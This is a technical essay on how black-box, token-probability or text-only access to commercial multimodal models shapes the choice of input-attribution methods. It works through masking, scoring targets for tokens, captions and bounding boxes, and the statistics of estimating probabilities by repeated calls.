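# Why black-box access changes the choice of explanation method for large multimodal models

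## What a forward interface gives and what it withholds

An input attribution scores or ranks the parts of a model's input by how much the model's output depends on them. Given a photograph and a question about it, the attribution marks the parts of the photograph that led the model to its answer. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), a workshop submission on driving, describes a car that brakes when its model reports a pedestrian in the crosswalk, while several pedestrians are in view. To trust the system, an engineer has to know which of them the model reacted to.

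Attribution methods were developed on image classifiers, which return one probability per class. Researchers could usually run these classifiers on their own machines and inspect all their internals. Large multimodal models take images and text as input and write text one token at a time. They are harder to explain because their output can be a word, a paragraph or the coordinates of a box, and because companies let outsiders query many of the strongest models but not inspect their internals.

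Many of the established methods rely on gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Researchers who avoid gradients give two separate reasons. The first is that computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which the company keeps private. The second is that gradients are an unreliable guide to what a generated answer depends on, as Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. This problem would remain even for someone who has the weights. The argument about access depends on what each service returns, so anyone can check it.

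### From pixels to an answer

A multimodal model typically starts by cutting the image into small square patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens (short words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each. The language model then processes the image and text vectors together as one sequence. An image can produce many patches, up to 30,000 for the GPT-5.6 models according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*.

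The model uses that sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The service picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again for the next one. Each run from input to output is a forward pass. A model call is one request to the model, so a forty-token answer takes about forty forward passes but only one call.

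A backward pass starts from one number at the output, such as the log probability of "yes", and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer back to the pixels. This produces a derivative for every pixel at once, which measures how fast the number would change if that pixel changed a little. The computation needs the model's weights and the internal values from the forward pass. A forward interface provides neither, because it only lets a user send inputs and receive outputs. A user who wants to know what a part of the image contributes has to change that part and call the model again.

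### Covering parts of the image

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a kitchen and asked, "Is there a kettle in this picture? Answer yes or no," and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 (all the figures in this example are invented). An analyst divides the photograph into 64 regions. An 8-by-8 grid would work, but superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, tend to follow the edges of objects better. Gu and colleagues use 64 superpixels in their tests on image classifiers. The regions need not line up with the model's own patches.

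A mask is a choice of regions to keep. Everything outside them gives way to a baseline such as black or blur:

$$x_S = m(S) \odot x + (1 - m(S)) \odot x_0$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_0$ the baseline image and $S$ the set of regions to keep. The grid $m(S)$ is 1 at every pixel inside those regions and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Suppose the kettle occupies three regions. The analyst tracks one number throughout, called the target score, which here is the probability of "yes". With only those three regions visible, the probability is 0.90, which is their sufficiency score. With those three covered and the other 61 visible, it drops from 0.95 to 0.35, so their necessity score is the difference, 0.60. Gu and colleagues define necessity as one minus the remaining probability, which gives 0.65 here. For any one image the two versions differ by a constant, so they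 rank sets of regions in the same order.

The result may be 0.35 rather than zero because a hob and a row of mugs make a kettle likely on their own, or because the black patch has the outline of a kettle and the model responds to it. A blurred baseline softens the outline but leaves a kettle-coloured smudge. The score always depends partly on the baseline, so two analysts with different baselines can get different attributions for the same answer.

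Perturbation methods score regions of an input by masking it many times and comparing the model's outputs. An input with 64 regions has $2^{64}$ possible masks, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to try, so these methods differ largely in which small share of the masks they test. All of them need a target score from the model after each mask, so the type of access matters.

### Four levels of access

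People use "black box" for several quite different situations. The levels below run from most to least, and each includes everything under it.

| Level | What the user can obtain | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full access | Weights, internal values, and the gradient of any output number | Nothing in principle; memory and computing time set the limits |
| 2. Forced scoring | The probability of any token, or any text, that the user chooses in advance | Gradients, attention maps, internal values |
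| 3. Own-token probabilities | The probability of each token the model itself wrote, often with a few of the likeliest alternatives | The probability of a chosen text that the model did not write |
| 4. Text only | The written answer | Every probability, except as an estimate from repeated calls |

Forced scoring makes masking methods easy to apply. The analyst fixes the answer, varies the image, and records the probability the model assigns to that answer each time, multiplying the token probabilities if the answer is long. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) use forced scoring on text models, making the model take the required tokens and collecting the probabilities it computes along the way. They note that this is easy when the model runs locally rather than behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Part of their calculation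 also sums over every token in the vocabulary, so an interface that returns only a short list of alternative tokens would not be enough.

Own-token probabilities are nearly as good for the kettle question. Even when the model writes "No", the word "Yes" will almost certainly be among the top alternatives at that position, and the analyst can read its probability there. The method can fail for longer answers. Suppose the model describes the full photograph as "A steel kettle stands on the hob", but writes "A steel pan stands on the hob" when the kettle is masked. The analyst may still find "kettle" among the alternatives listed for the third word. (If it is missing, the analyst learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed.) But from the fourth word on, every probability assumes that the sentence already contains "pan", so the analyst cannot work out the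 target score, which is the probability of the original sentence.

When the interface returns only text, small effects disappear. A mask that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55 will still produce the word "yes" more often than not. Repeating the call many times and counting the answers can reveal the change. The standard error of a proportion $p$ over $N$ calls is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so at $p = 0.9$ each mask needs a hundred calls for an error of 0.03 and nine hundred for an error of 0.01. For longer answers, methods usually compare texts. PixelSHAP, the method in *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic*, hides whole objects and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. The similarity can come from a separate program that maps sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors. PixelSHAP therefore needs only text from the model it explains, though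 the result then also depends on the similarity program.

### What papers mean by "black box"

Gu and colleagues describe their setting as "a black-box, forward-only interface". Their search uses no gradients, so the description is accurate in that respect. But their target score is the probability of an answer token under a fixed prompt, and the multimodal models they test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, have open weights, so a researcher can run them and read the probability of any token. In the table's terms, this is forced scoring, although both models allow full access.

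Other writers define black-box access more narrowly. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) separates white-box methods, gray-box methods that depend on the model's token scores, and a strictly black-box setting where the user sees only text. By this definition, Gu and colleagues have a gray-box method. Rezaee and colleagues also test on models with public weights, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but treat them as closed and work from generated text.

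None of this makes the forward-only methods wrong, but a paper's label is a poor guide to whether its method will run against a commercial service. A yes/no target like the ones Gu and colleagues use would still work if the service returned only the probabilities of the tokens it generated. A method that scores a whole caption would not, and if the service returned only text, both would need a new target. For Qwen and LLaVA, lack of access can't be the reason for avoiding gradients, which leaves only the argument from fit.

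### What the three large providers return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its two main interfaces, documents requests that can include images and an optional field, logprobs, that returns the log probability of each output token. Users can set another field to request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the service sometimes returns fewer. These log probabilities cover only output tokens, so a user can't submit a finished answer and get its log probability.

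The same interface offers a partial workaround by letting a user add a bias to a chosen token before sampling. A large enough bias forces the model to write that token, which might reveal a missing first word. But OpenAI's description of the field leaves unclear whether the reported probabilities include the bias. The request also applies each token's bias to the whole answer, so the workaround is mostly limited to one-word answers.

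The strongest models do not provide even token probabilities. OpenAI tells developers to remove the log probability fields whenever the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, is not "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A user can therefore get token probabilities from GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning switched off, but only text from GPT-6 Astra.

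Actual support has also been less consistent than the reference suggests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users switched reasoning off and tested several older models. One user got five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned server errors when asked for two or more. Another user later got twenty from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4-mini. These are users' tests and may not carry over to GPT-6, but they are a reason to check that 20 alternatives are available before planning an experiment that needs them.

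Google's support for log probabilities in Gemini has been inconsistent. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. By late October, users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* were reporting that the feature had stopped working on the Gemini 2.5 series without notice. A later thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to return the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model".

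In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing log probabilities were a bug. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forum reply is thin evidence for a company's policy, and Google Cloud's reference still lists the log probability fields, with a setting for the number of alternatives. But the reply is consistent with the error messages and with *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, in which a developer moving to Google's newer interface found no such fields. It is safest to assume that the 3.X models return only text. Nobody outside Google can now repeat an attribution study that used Gemini 3 Pro's log probabilities when they were available.

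Anthropic's position is clearest in its compatibility layer, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format and passes them to Claude. The Chinese edition of the documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists logprobs as ignored, as did the 2025 English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*. According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer silently drops most unsupported fields, so a script that requests probabilities gets a normal answer without them.

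Users can still count repeated answers from Claude, but Anthropic allows only one answer per request. From Claude 4.7 on, the layer also rejects any temperature below 1 and any top_p other than the default of 0.99. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and top_p cuts off the least likely tokens. With the temperature fixed at 1, the counts roughly reflect the model's own probabilities. The top_p cut-off is a bigger problem because it hides unlikely answers. If a mask lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.005 and raises that of "no" to 0.995, "yes" falls outside the 0.99 and never appears, however often the user asks.

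Bounding boxes are easier to get than probabilities. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains how to get boxes and points from Claude in pixel coordinates. In an older example, the developer Willison got boxes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as four numbers on a scale from 0 to 1000. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for the company's other main interface, defines click positions for models that operate a computer. A user can also ask for four coordinates in a fixed JSON format. But a box in this form is just text, and its probabilities may be missing even when the model supports them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user got log probabilities in ordinary answers but an empty list when the request fixed a JSON format.

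Two problems affect any masking experiment on these services. Anthropic resizes images before Claude processes them, so a sharp mask edge in the analyst's file may be blurred when it reaches the model. OpenAI does not guarantee the same result for identical requests, even with its (now deprecated) seed setting. An analyst should first send the unmasked image several times to measure how much the target score varies when the input stays the same.

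### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model writes reasoning text between the image and the answer, and the user may never see it. OpenAI offers an encrypted copy of these tokens, which a developer can send back in a later turn but cannot read. The probability of an answer token therefore depends on the reasoning text as well as on the image and the prompt.

Write $x$ for the image and question together, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The quantity an attribution should track is the overall probability of the answer, which averages over all the reasoning the model might have written:

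$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The probability attached to the answer token is $p(a \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is the one piece of reasoning the model happened to generate in that call.

Suppose that part of the kettle is masked, and that the model's reasoning then ends in "kettle" in six runs out of ten and "no kettle" in four. In each run, the model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.999. A single call would therefore report the probability of "yes" as either 0.999 or 0.001, and neither is close to the figure that matters, the average over runs, which is about 0.60. If the unmasked image gives 0.999 every time, an analyst who makes one call on the masked image would see no change six times in ten and conclude that the covered region was irrelevant.

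A reasoning model's answer probability varies with the reasoning it samples, so the analyst has to average over many calls. When the reasoning has already settled the answer, each probability is close to 0 or 1, and averaging them gives almost the same result as counting the yes answers. Token probabilities help only when the reasoning leaves the answer open. Losing log probabilities on reasoning models therefore harms attribution less than it first seems to. The larger problem is the randomness in the reasoning, which requires extra calls with or without log probabilities.

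With forced scoring on an open model, it is easy to make the mistake of keeping the reasoning from the unmasked image while scoring the answer against masked ones. Since that reasoning already states that there is a kettle, nearly every mask will appear to have little effect. This measures how much the answer still depends on the image once the reasoning is fixed, which is narrower than how much it depends on the image overall. Switching the reasoning off, where the service allows it, gives a clean $p(a \mid x)$, but the model then works differently from the one whose answer needed explaining.

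### How far behind the open models are

This would matter less if the best models were open. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. This estimate is for general capability, and the gap on images could be wider or narrower, since an open model can do very well on text and accept no images at all.

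Some open models accept images. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* for April 2026 list one from Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which takes text and images and writes text. The level of access depends on the interface as well as the model. Google also sells Gemma 4 as a hosted service, and a customer who uses it that way gets only what the service returns, while someone who downloads the weights has full access to the model.

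The models tested in attribution papers lag by much more than four months. A 2026 paper by Gu and colleagues tests one multimodal model from 2025 with about three billion parameters and one from 2023 with about seven billion. Small models make sense for research that needs thousands of forward passes per image. But success on LLaVA-v1.5 is weak evidence that a method will work on a model on the scale of Astra, and open weights don't make that evidence stronger until someone runs the experiments on larger models.

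Whether the four months matter depends on whether the user can choose the model. A hospital or a carmaker with that choice could take an open model, accept a modest loss in ability, and use any explanation method, including those that need gradients. An auditor investigating a mistake made by a closed product cannot switch models. An open model may give the same wrong answer because of a different part of the picture, in which case its attribution would not explain the closed product's mistake.

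## Turning an answer, a text or a box into a number to explain

Whether the model is open or closed, every attribution method needs a target score, which the analyst has to choose before masking anything. Masking methods compare this score across images, and a gradient measures how fast it changes. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, note that methods built for classifiers can explain only a scalar (one real number), while an object detector returns many boxes and scores at once.

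An image classifier returns a probability for "kettle" under every mask, and that probability is the number to explain. A model that generates text may write "A steel kettle stands on the hob" under one mask and "A steel pan stands on the hob" under another, and one sentence can't be subtracted from the other. The model does compute probabilities, but it computes a separate set for every token.

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) call a function that turns output text into a real number a "scalarizer". The choice of function determines what the attribution explains. For the same photograph, the attribution maps for the word "kettle", the whole sentence and the box around the kettle can differ and all be correct.

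### Adding up token probabilities

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, apply forced scoring in a method called EAGLE. The user chooses which tokens of the original answer to explain, and EAGLE adds up their probabilities:

$$s_{\text{insight}}(S) = \sum_{t \in T} p(y_t \mid x_S, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $x_S$ is the image with only the regions in $S$ visible, $q$ is the prompt, $T$ is the set of chosen positions, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the original answer. This "insight score" is a sufficiency score for a group of tokens. For the necessity score, EAGLE removes $S$ from the image and adds up one minus each token's probability. It then looks for regions that make the sum of the two scores large.

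The table gives invented figures for the kitchen photograph and its seven-word caption, treating each word as one token.

| Token | Full image | Kettle covered | Whole image black |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| steel | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| kettle | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| stands | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| on | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| hob | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
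| Sum | 5.45 | 4.38 | 3.65 |

Covering the kettle lowers the probability of "kettle" by 83%, but the sentence score by only 20%. Two thirds of the sentence score remains when the whole image is black, because grammar alone makes words like "on" and "the" likely. Forced scoring adds to the problem because the model scores "hob" after being given "A steel kettle stands on the", which already makes "hob" likely. If a caption mentions the kettle twice, the second mention will look almost independent of the image.

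A token whose probability stays the same under every mask adds a constant to the total, so it can't change the ranking of the regions. Small changes in many tokens can distort the ranking because they add up. In a forty-token answer, a drift of 0.02 per token adds up to 0.80, which is more than the 0.75 drop for the word "kettle" when a mask hides the kettle.

Chen and colleagues therefore also report results for "sensitive tokens", those that change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked. In the table these are "steel", "kettle" and "hob". The sum of their probabilities drops from 2.20 to 1.18 when the kettle is covered, a fall of 46% instead of 20%. The paper describes the threshold as a change in logits, the scores before softmax, but its formulas use probabilities. The difference matters because, for a token at a probability of 0.5, a logit change of 0.2 moves the probability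 by only about 0.05. The example here applies the threshold to probabilities.

Counting predictable words makes the measured effect of image regions look smaller. Chen and colleagues use two standard measures, both based on the area under the curve of the target score. Insertion adds the top-ranked regions to a blank image, so higher is better. Deletion removes them from the full image, so lower is better. On MMVP, a set of questions about images, EAGLE's rankings for LLaVA-1.5 score 0.796 on insertion and 0.747 on deletion when every token counts. With only sensitive tokens, the scores are 0.687 and 0.503, so the gap between them grows from about 0.05 to 0.18. On captions, it grows from 0.14 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak effects on MMVP to answers that rely largely on reasoning and language habits, and the wider gap with sensitive tokens fits that explanation.

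### How much one word depends on the image

The 0.2 rule compares a word's probability on the full image with its probability on a black image, so it can miss a word that depends on the picture. Suppose "steel" has a probability of 0.40 on the black image, 0.85 once the kettle is visible, and 0.45 on the full image, which also shows a copper pan and some brass taps. The first and last probabilities differ by only 0.05, so the rule would not count "steel" as sensitive.

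EAGLE's influence score uses the whole curve instead. After the search has ranked the regions, the method reveals them one by one and records the token's probability $p_t(r)$ with the top $r$ regions visible:

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \Big( p_t(r) - \min_{j} p_t(j) \Big)$$

A word whose probability doesn't depend on the image has a flat curve and a score of zero. Any rise above the lowest point adds to the score, even if the probability later falls. Chen and colleagues introduce this score because they distrust the comparison between full image and no image, but they still use that comparison to choose the sensitive tokens in their own evaluation. That evaluation would therefore exclude words like "steel" in this example.

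The paper's formula also disagrees with the algorithm in its appendix. The formula adds up how far the curve lies above its minimum, while the algorithm adds up how far it lies below its maximum. If a word's probability runs 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 as four regions appear, the formula gives 2.1 and the algorithm gives 0.7. If it runs 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, the results swap. Both versions give zero for a flat curve, but they can rank two image-dependent words in opposite orders, so anyone comparing influence scores needs to know which version produced them.

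### Yes or no

A question with a one-word answer avoids most of these problems, because there is only one token to score and no earlier words in the response from which the model could infer it. Chen and colleagues do this with RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. They prompt the model to answer strictly with "Yes" or "No" before explaining itself, and their target is the first token, restricted to those two words.

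When a model answers wrongly, EAGLE explains the answer it should have given. If the model wrongly says "Yes", the target score is the probability of "No". The resulting map ranks regions from those that support the right answer to those that count against it. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the mistake to a surfboard.

Scoring is hard when a mask stops the model from answering in the expected form. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.95 on the full image and "No" has the other 0.05. Under a heavy mask, "Yes" falls to 0.30 and "No" rises to 0.10, while the remaining 0.60 goes to openings such as "I can't tell". The raw probability of "Yes" has dropped by 0.65, but its share of the two permitted answers has only dropped from 0.95 to 0.75. The raw drop mixes a loss of evidence for "Yes" with the model's reaction to a damaged picture, while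 the change in share leaves out most of that reaction. An analyst also has to add up the probabilities of a word's variants, since "Yes" and "yes" are usually separate tokens.

### Sums, products and logarithms

When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities can be added or multiplied. Multiplying them gives the probability of the exact text. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives an average that doesn't shrink merely because the answer is long.

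These choices can reverse the result. Suppose an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 on the full image. One mask leaves the first two unchanged and lowers the third to 0.01. Another lowers all three to 0.5.

| | Full image | One token destroyed | All tokens weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Product | 0.729 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| Average log probability | −0.11 | −1.61 | −0.69 |

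The sum falls more when every token is weakened, while the product and the average logarithm fall far more when one token is destroyed. Most people would prefer the product if the destroyed token is "kettle", but probably the sum if it is a comma.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log probability, partly to adjust for length and partly because log probabilities tend to respond more linearly to changes in the input, which helps methods that fit a linear model to the results. Shilpika and colleagues define a prompt token's attribution as the log of a ratio, which is the probability of the response given the full prompt divided by its probability when that token's value is left open.

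A log score can give too much weight to changes in very small probabilities. A fall from 0.90 to 0.15 and a fall from 0.006 to 0.001 both divide the probability by six, so both score 1.79, although the model would almost never have written the word before or after the second fall. Under heavy masks, most of the change in a log score may come from these small probabilities.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that, under strong perturbations, a token can be missing from an interface's short list of alternatives. Logarithms also make this problem worse. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), which traces answers to parts of a text, ran into a similar limit in its experiments. Its own method works through commercial interfaces that return token log probabilities, but a competing method, ContextCite, had to run on a local machine because it needs the model's full distribution.

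### Comparing whole texts

When the model returns only text, the target score can be the similarity between its answer to the perturbed input and its original answer, as in PixelSHAP. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared five ways of measuring this similarity with one that uses the model's own probabilities. They perturbed documents by removing sentences, phrases or words, but the five measures need only the two answers, so they would work just as well for images.

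| Scalarizer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log probability of the original answer under the model being explained |
| Sim | Cosine similarity between embeddings of the two answers |
| BERT | BERTScore, which matches the words of the two answers by their meaning in context |
| BART | Log probability of the original answer under a second model that has read the new one |
| SUMM | The same as BART, with a summarising model as the second model |
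| Log NLI | Log odds, from a second model, that the original answer implies the new one |

Cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors that represent two texts (their embeddings) point in the same direction. BART and SUMM are a form of forced scoring that uses an open model, because the closed model's probabilities are unavailable. The open model takes the new answer as input and scores the old one.

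The researchers computed attributions with each function and compared how they ranked the parts of the input, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. For one summarising model, BART and SUMM correlated at 0.95, and Sim and BERT at 0.91. The five text-only functions all correlated with one another at 0.68 or more, but none correlated with Log Prob above 0.58. In a question-answering test with another model, the highest correlation with Log Prob was 0.47.

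So the text-only functions agree with each other much better than they agree with the model's own probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say some of them give explanations close to those from log probabilities, but a correlation of 0.58 is weaker than that suggests. They make a better case with a second test, which removed the top-ranked parts of the input and measured how much the output changed. Attributions usually did best when the change was measured with the same function that had produced them. Log Prob did well regardless of which function was used to measure the change, and the researchers recommend it wherever probabilities are available. BERT was the best substitute.

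In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, by contrast, 57% thought the BERT explanations were more faithful to the model and 35% chose Log Prob. The researchers suggest that having only text access may sometimes be no disadvantage. The survey is weak support for that, as they partly concede, because participants can judge whether highlighted text looks like a sensible reason for a summary but can't see what the model used.

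Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, apply the embedding approach to images. They embed the caption $c$ of the full image and the caption $c'$ of each masked one, and use the cosine between them as the target score:

$$s = \cos\big(E(c), E(c')\big)$$

One objection to explaining a caption token by token is that it loses the meaning of the sentence, which depends on how the words combine. Another is that a separate attribution for each token multiplies the computation. The objection about meaning is stronger, because the extra computation is sometimes avoidable. With forced scoring, one forward pass gives the probability of every token in a fixed caption, so a method that uses a fixed set of masks can explain all the tokens from the same runs. A search method can't share runs so easily, because each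 target leads it to different masks.

Similarity scores compare the meaning of two captions, whereas forced scoring measures the probability of the original wording. Suppose the original caption is "A steel kettle stands on the hob" and masking the window changes it to "A metal kettle sits on the stove". The probability of the original wording may have fallen even though the model still detects the kettle, but a good embedding should give the two captions a high similarity. However, "A steel pan stands on the hob" may also get a high similarity, since it shares six of seven words with the original. If the metal kettle scores 0.88 and the steel pan 0.85, the score barely distinguishes a change of phrasing from a change of object. Negation can be worse, because "There is a kettle" and "There is no kettle" contradict each other but may score as similar because they are about the same thing.

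Log NLI should handle negation better, since a statement doesn't imply its own denial, but it can miss lost detail. If the masked image produces "There is something on the hob", the original caption implies this vaguer sentence, so the score stays high even though the new caption no longer mentions the kettle. Monteiro Paes and colleagues allow for a version that tests the implication in both directions, which would detect the loss.

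Rezaee and colleagues made a similar substitution when they adapted LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many perturbations. Their version scores each perturbation by how far the generated text degrades, rather than by the model's log-likelihoods, which the standard version needs.

### Estimating a probability by counting

For a short answer, the analyst can repeat the call $m$ times and use the proportion of calls that return a given answer, such as "yes", instead of comparing texts. Each call counts as 1 if it returns "yes" and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the true probability of "yes", $p$. Squaring 1 or 0 leaves it unchanged, so the expected square is also $p$, and the variance of a single call is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $m$ independent calls divides this variance by $m$, so the standard error of the proportion is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$.

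At $p = 0.5$ this error is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, so an error of 0.1 takes 25 calls and an error of 0.05 takes 100. Halving the error always requires four times as many calls.

Some uses of estimated probabilities can tolerate large errors. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which tests whether one model derives from another, estimates next-token probabilities by counting matches in up to 16 samples. At $p = 0.5$, sixteen samples give a standard error of 0.125. The test can tolerate this because it uses three million text passages and needs only a roughly correct ranking of the probabilities. An attribution has to be right about individual regions and can't average out errors over millions of other cases.

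Suppose a search is choosing between two regions, and the model's true probability of answering "yes" is 0.60 when shown the first and 0.50 when shown the second. If the search estimates each probability from 25 calls, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the true difference of 0.10. The search then picks the wrong region about 24% of the time. With 100 calls per region, it picks the wrong one about 8% of the time.

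The problem is much worse in a real search, which has more than two candidates. Suppose there are 64 regions, one with a true score of 0.60 and 63 with a true score of 0.50. At 25 calls each, the luckiest of the 63 will typically score about 0.73, and the best region ranks first only about one time in ten, after 1,600 calls in total. At 100 calls each, it ranks first a little under 40% of the time. The winner's measured score also tends to overstate its true score, because the search selects partly for luck. A greedy search adds one region at a time and keeps it, so a mistaken choice affects every later one.

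Counting does not work for long answers. If each token of a forty-token caption has a probability of 0.8, the exact caption appears about once in 7,500 calls. An analyst can instead average a similarity score over several new captions, and the error of that average also shrinks with the square root of the number of calls.

### Scoring a box

A box can be nearly right, so it is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a box 100 pixels square moves 20 pixels to the right, it shares 8,000 pixels with its old position and together they cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

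It may seem odd to explain a box at all, since it already marks the object. But Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors also use what lies outside the box, such as the tap above a sink. Their method, D-RISE, masks the image at random and compares the detector's new boxes with the one to be explained. A typical detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a position $L$, a list of class probabilities $P$ and an objectness score $O$, the probability that the box contains any object at all. D-RISE scores a candidate $j$ against the target $t$ by multiplying the three kinds of agreement:

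$$s(d_t, d_j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t \rVert \, \lVert P_j \rVert} \cdot O_j$$

The target score for the masked image is the highest value among all candidates. Suppose the best candidate is the shifted box above, with 0.8 for "kettle", 0.2 for "pan" and an objectness of 0.9. The class agreement is 0.97, so the score is 0.67 × 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.58. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply because a match should need every part to agree, so a perfectly placed box labelled "cat" should score close to zero. They leave out the objectness term for detectors that don't produce an objectness score.

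The target box can come from the model or from an analyst, who might draw one around a kettle that the detector missed and ask which regions help or hinder its detection. The same set of masked images works for every box in the picture.

Some detectors return less than the formula needs. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) uses YOLOv8, which doesn't output class probabilities unless modified, so the score uses only position and objectness. If the masked kettle now looks like a pan and the detector puts a confident "pan" box in the same place, this score will hardly change.

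Visual Precision Search, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, developed before EAGLE, replaces class agreement and objectness with the model's confidence $s_{c,i}$ that box $i$ contains the target class $c$. Its clue score is the best match when only the regions in $S$ are visible:

$$s_{\text{clue}}(S) = \max_i \; \text{IoU}(b_{\text{target}}, b_i) \cdot s_{c,i}$$

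The collaboration score is one minus the best match score, computed in the same way, after removing $S$ from the full image. The search maximises the sum of the clue and collaboration scores. Suppose the kettle regions alone give a box with an IoU of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.7, so the clue score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With those regions removed, the best box has an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.2. The collaboration score is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90, and the total is 1.53.

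In tests on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, using the clue score alone gave an insertion of 0.537 and a deletion of 0.080. The collaboration score alone gave 0.363 and 0.038, and the two together gave 0.546 and 0.038. Each score mainly improves the measure that resembles it, so these results are better evidence that the search optimises its target than that the target is the right one.

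### When the model writes the box as text

Grounding DINO outputs box coordinates as continuous numbers and attaches a confidence to each box. A large multimodal model usually writes a box as part of its answer. *A Unified Sequence Interface for Vision Tasks* (2022) describes an early version of this format, with five tokens for each detected object. *Florence-2* (2023) adds location tokens to the model's vocabulary and uses them to write the top left and bottom right corners. According to *InspectVLM* (2025), which builds on this design, there are 1,000 such tokens, and the model divides each pixel coordinate by the image's width or height and multiplies by 1,000. In an image 1,600 pixels wide, pixel 400 becomes 250.

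If an analyst used forced scoring to add up the probabilities of these tokens, as with words, harmless changes to the box would lower the score. Suppose the left edge of the box is at 250 with a probability of 0.40 and at 251 with 0.30. A mask that changes these to 0.10 and 0.60 cuts the target score by three quarters, although the most likely box moves by less than two pixels. IoU gives neighbouring positions nearly the same score, and it can be computed from text alone.

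IoU has its own cost, since it carries no information about how sure the model is. Florence-2 doesn't return a confidence for each box, so Chen and colleagues use IoU alone for it. They report that this makes it hard to find the regions whose removal quickly breaks a detection. (Florence-2 does compute a probability for each location token as it writes, so a researcher with the weights could try to build a confidence from those.)

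The hardest case is a mask that makes the box vanish. If a detector gives confidence scores, they usually fall gradually. As the kettle disappears, the confidence of its box may drop from 0.9 to 0.3 to 0.02, and the search can use each value to measure its progress. Visual Precision Search keeps every low-confidence box because discarding them could leave the search stuck. A model that writes boxes as text may return a good box under one mask and "There is no kettle in the image" under the next. The natural score for a missing box is zero, but then a mask that barely hides the kettle gets the same score as one that blacks out the entire kitchen.

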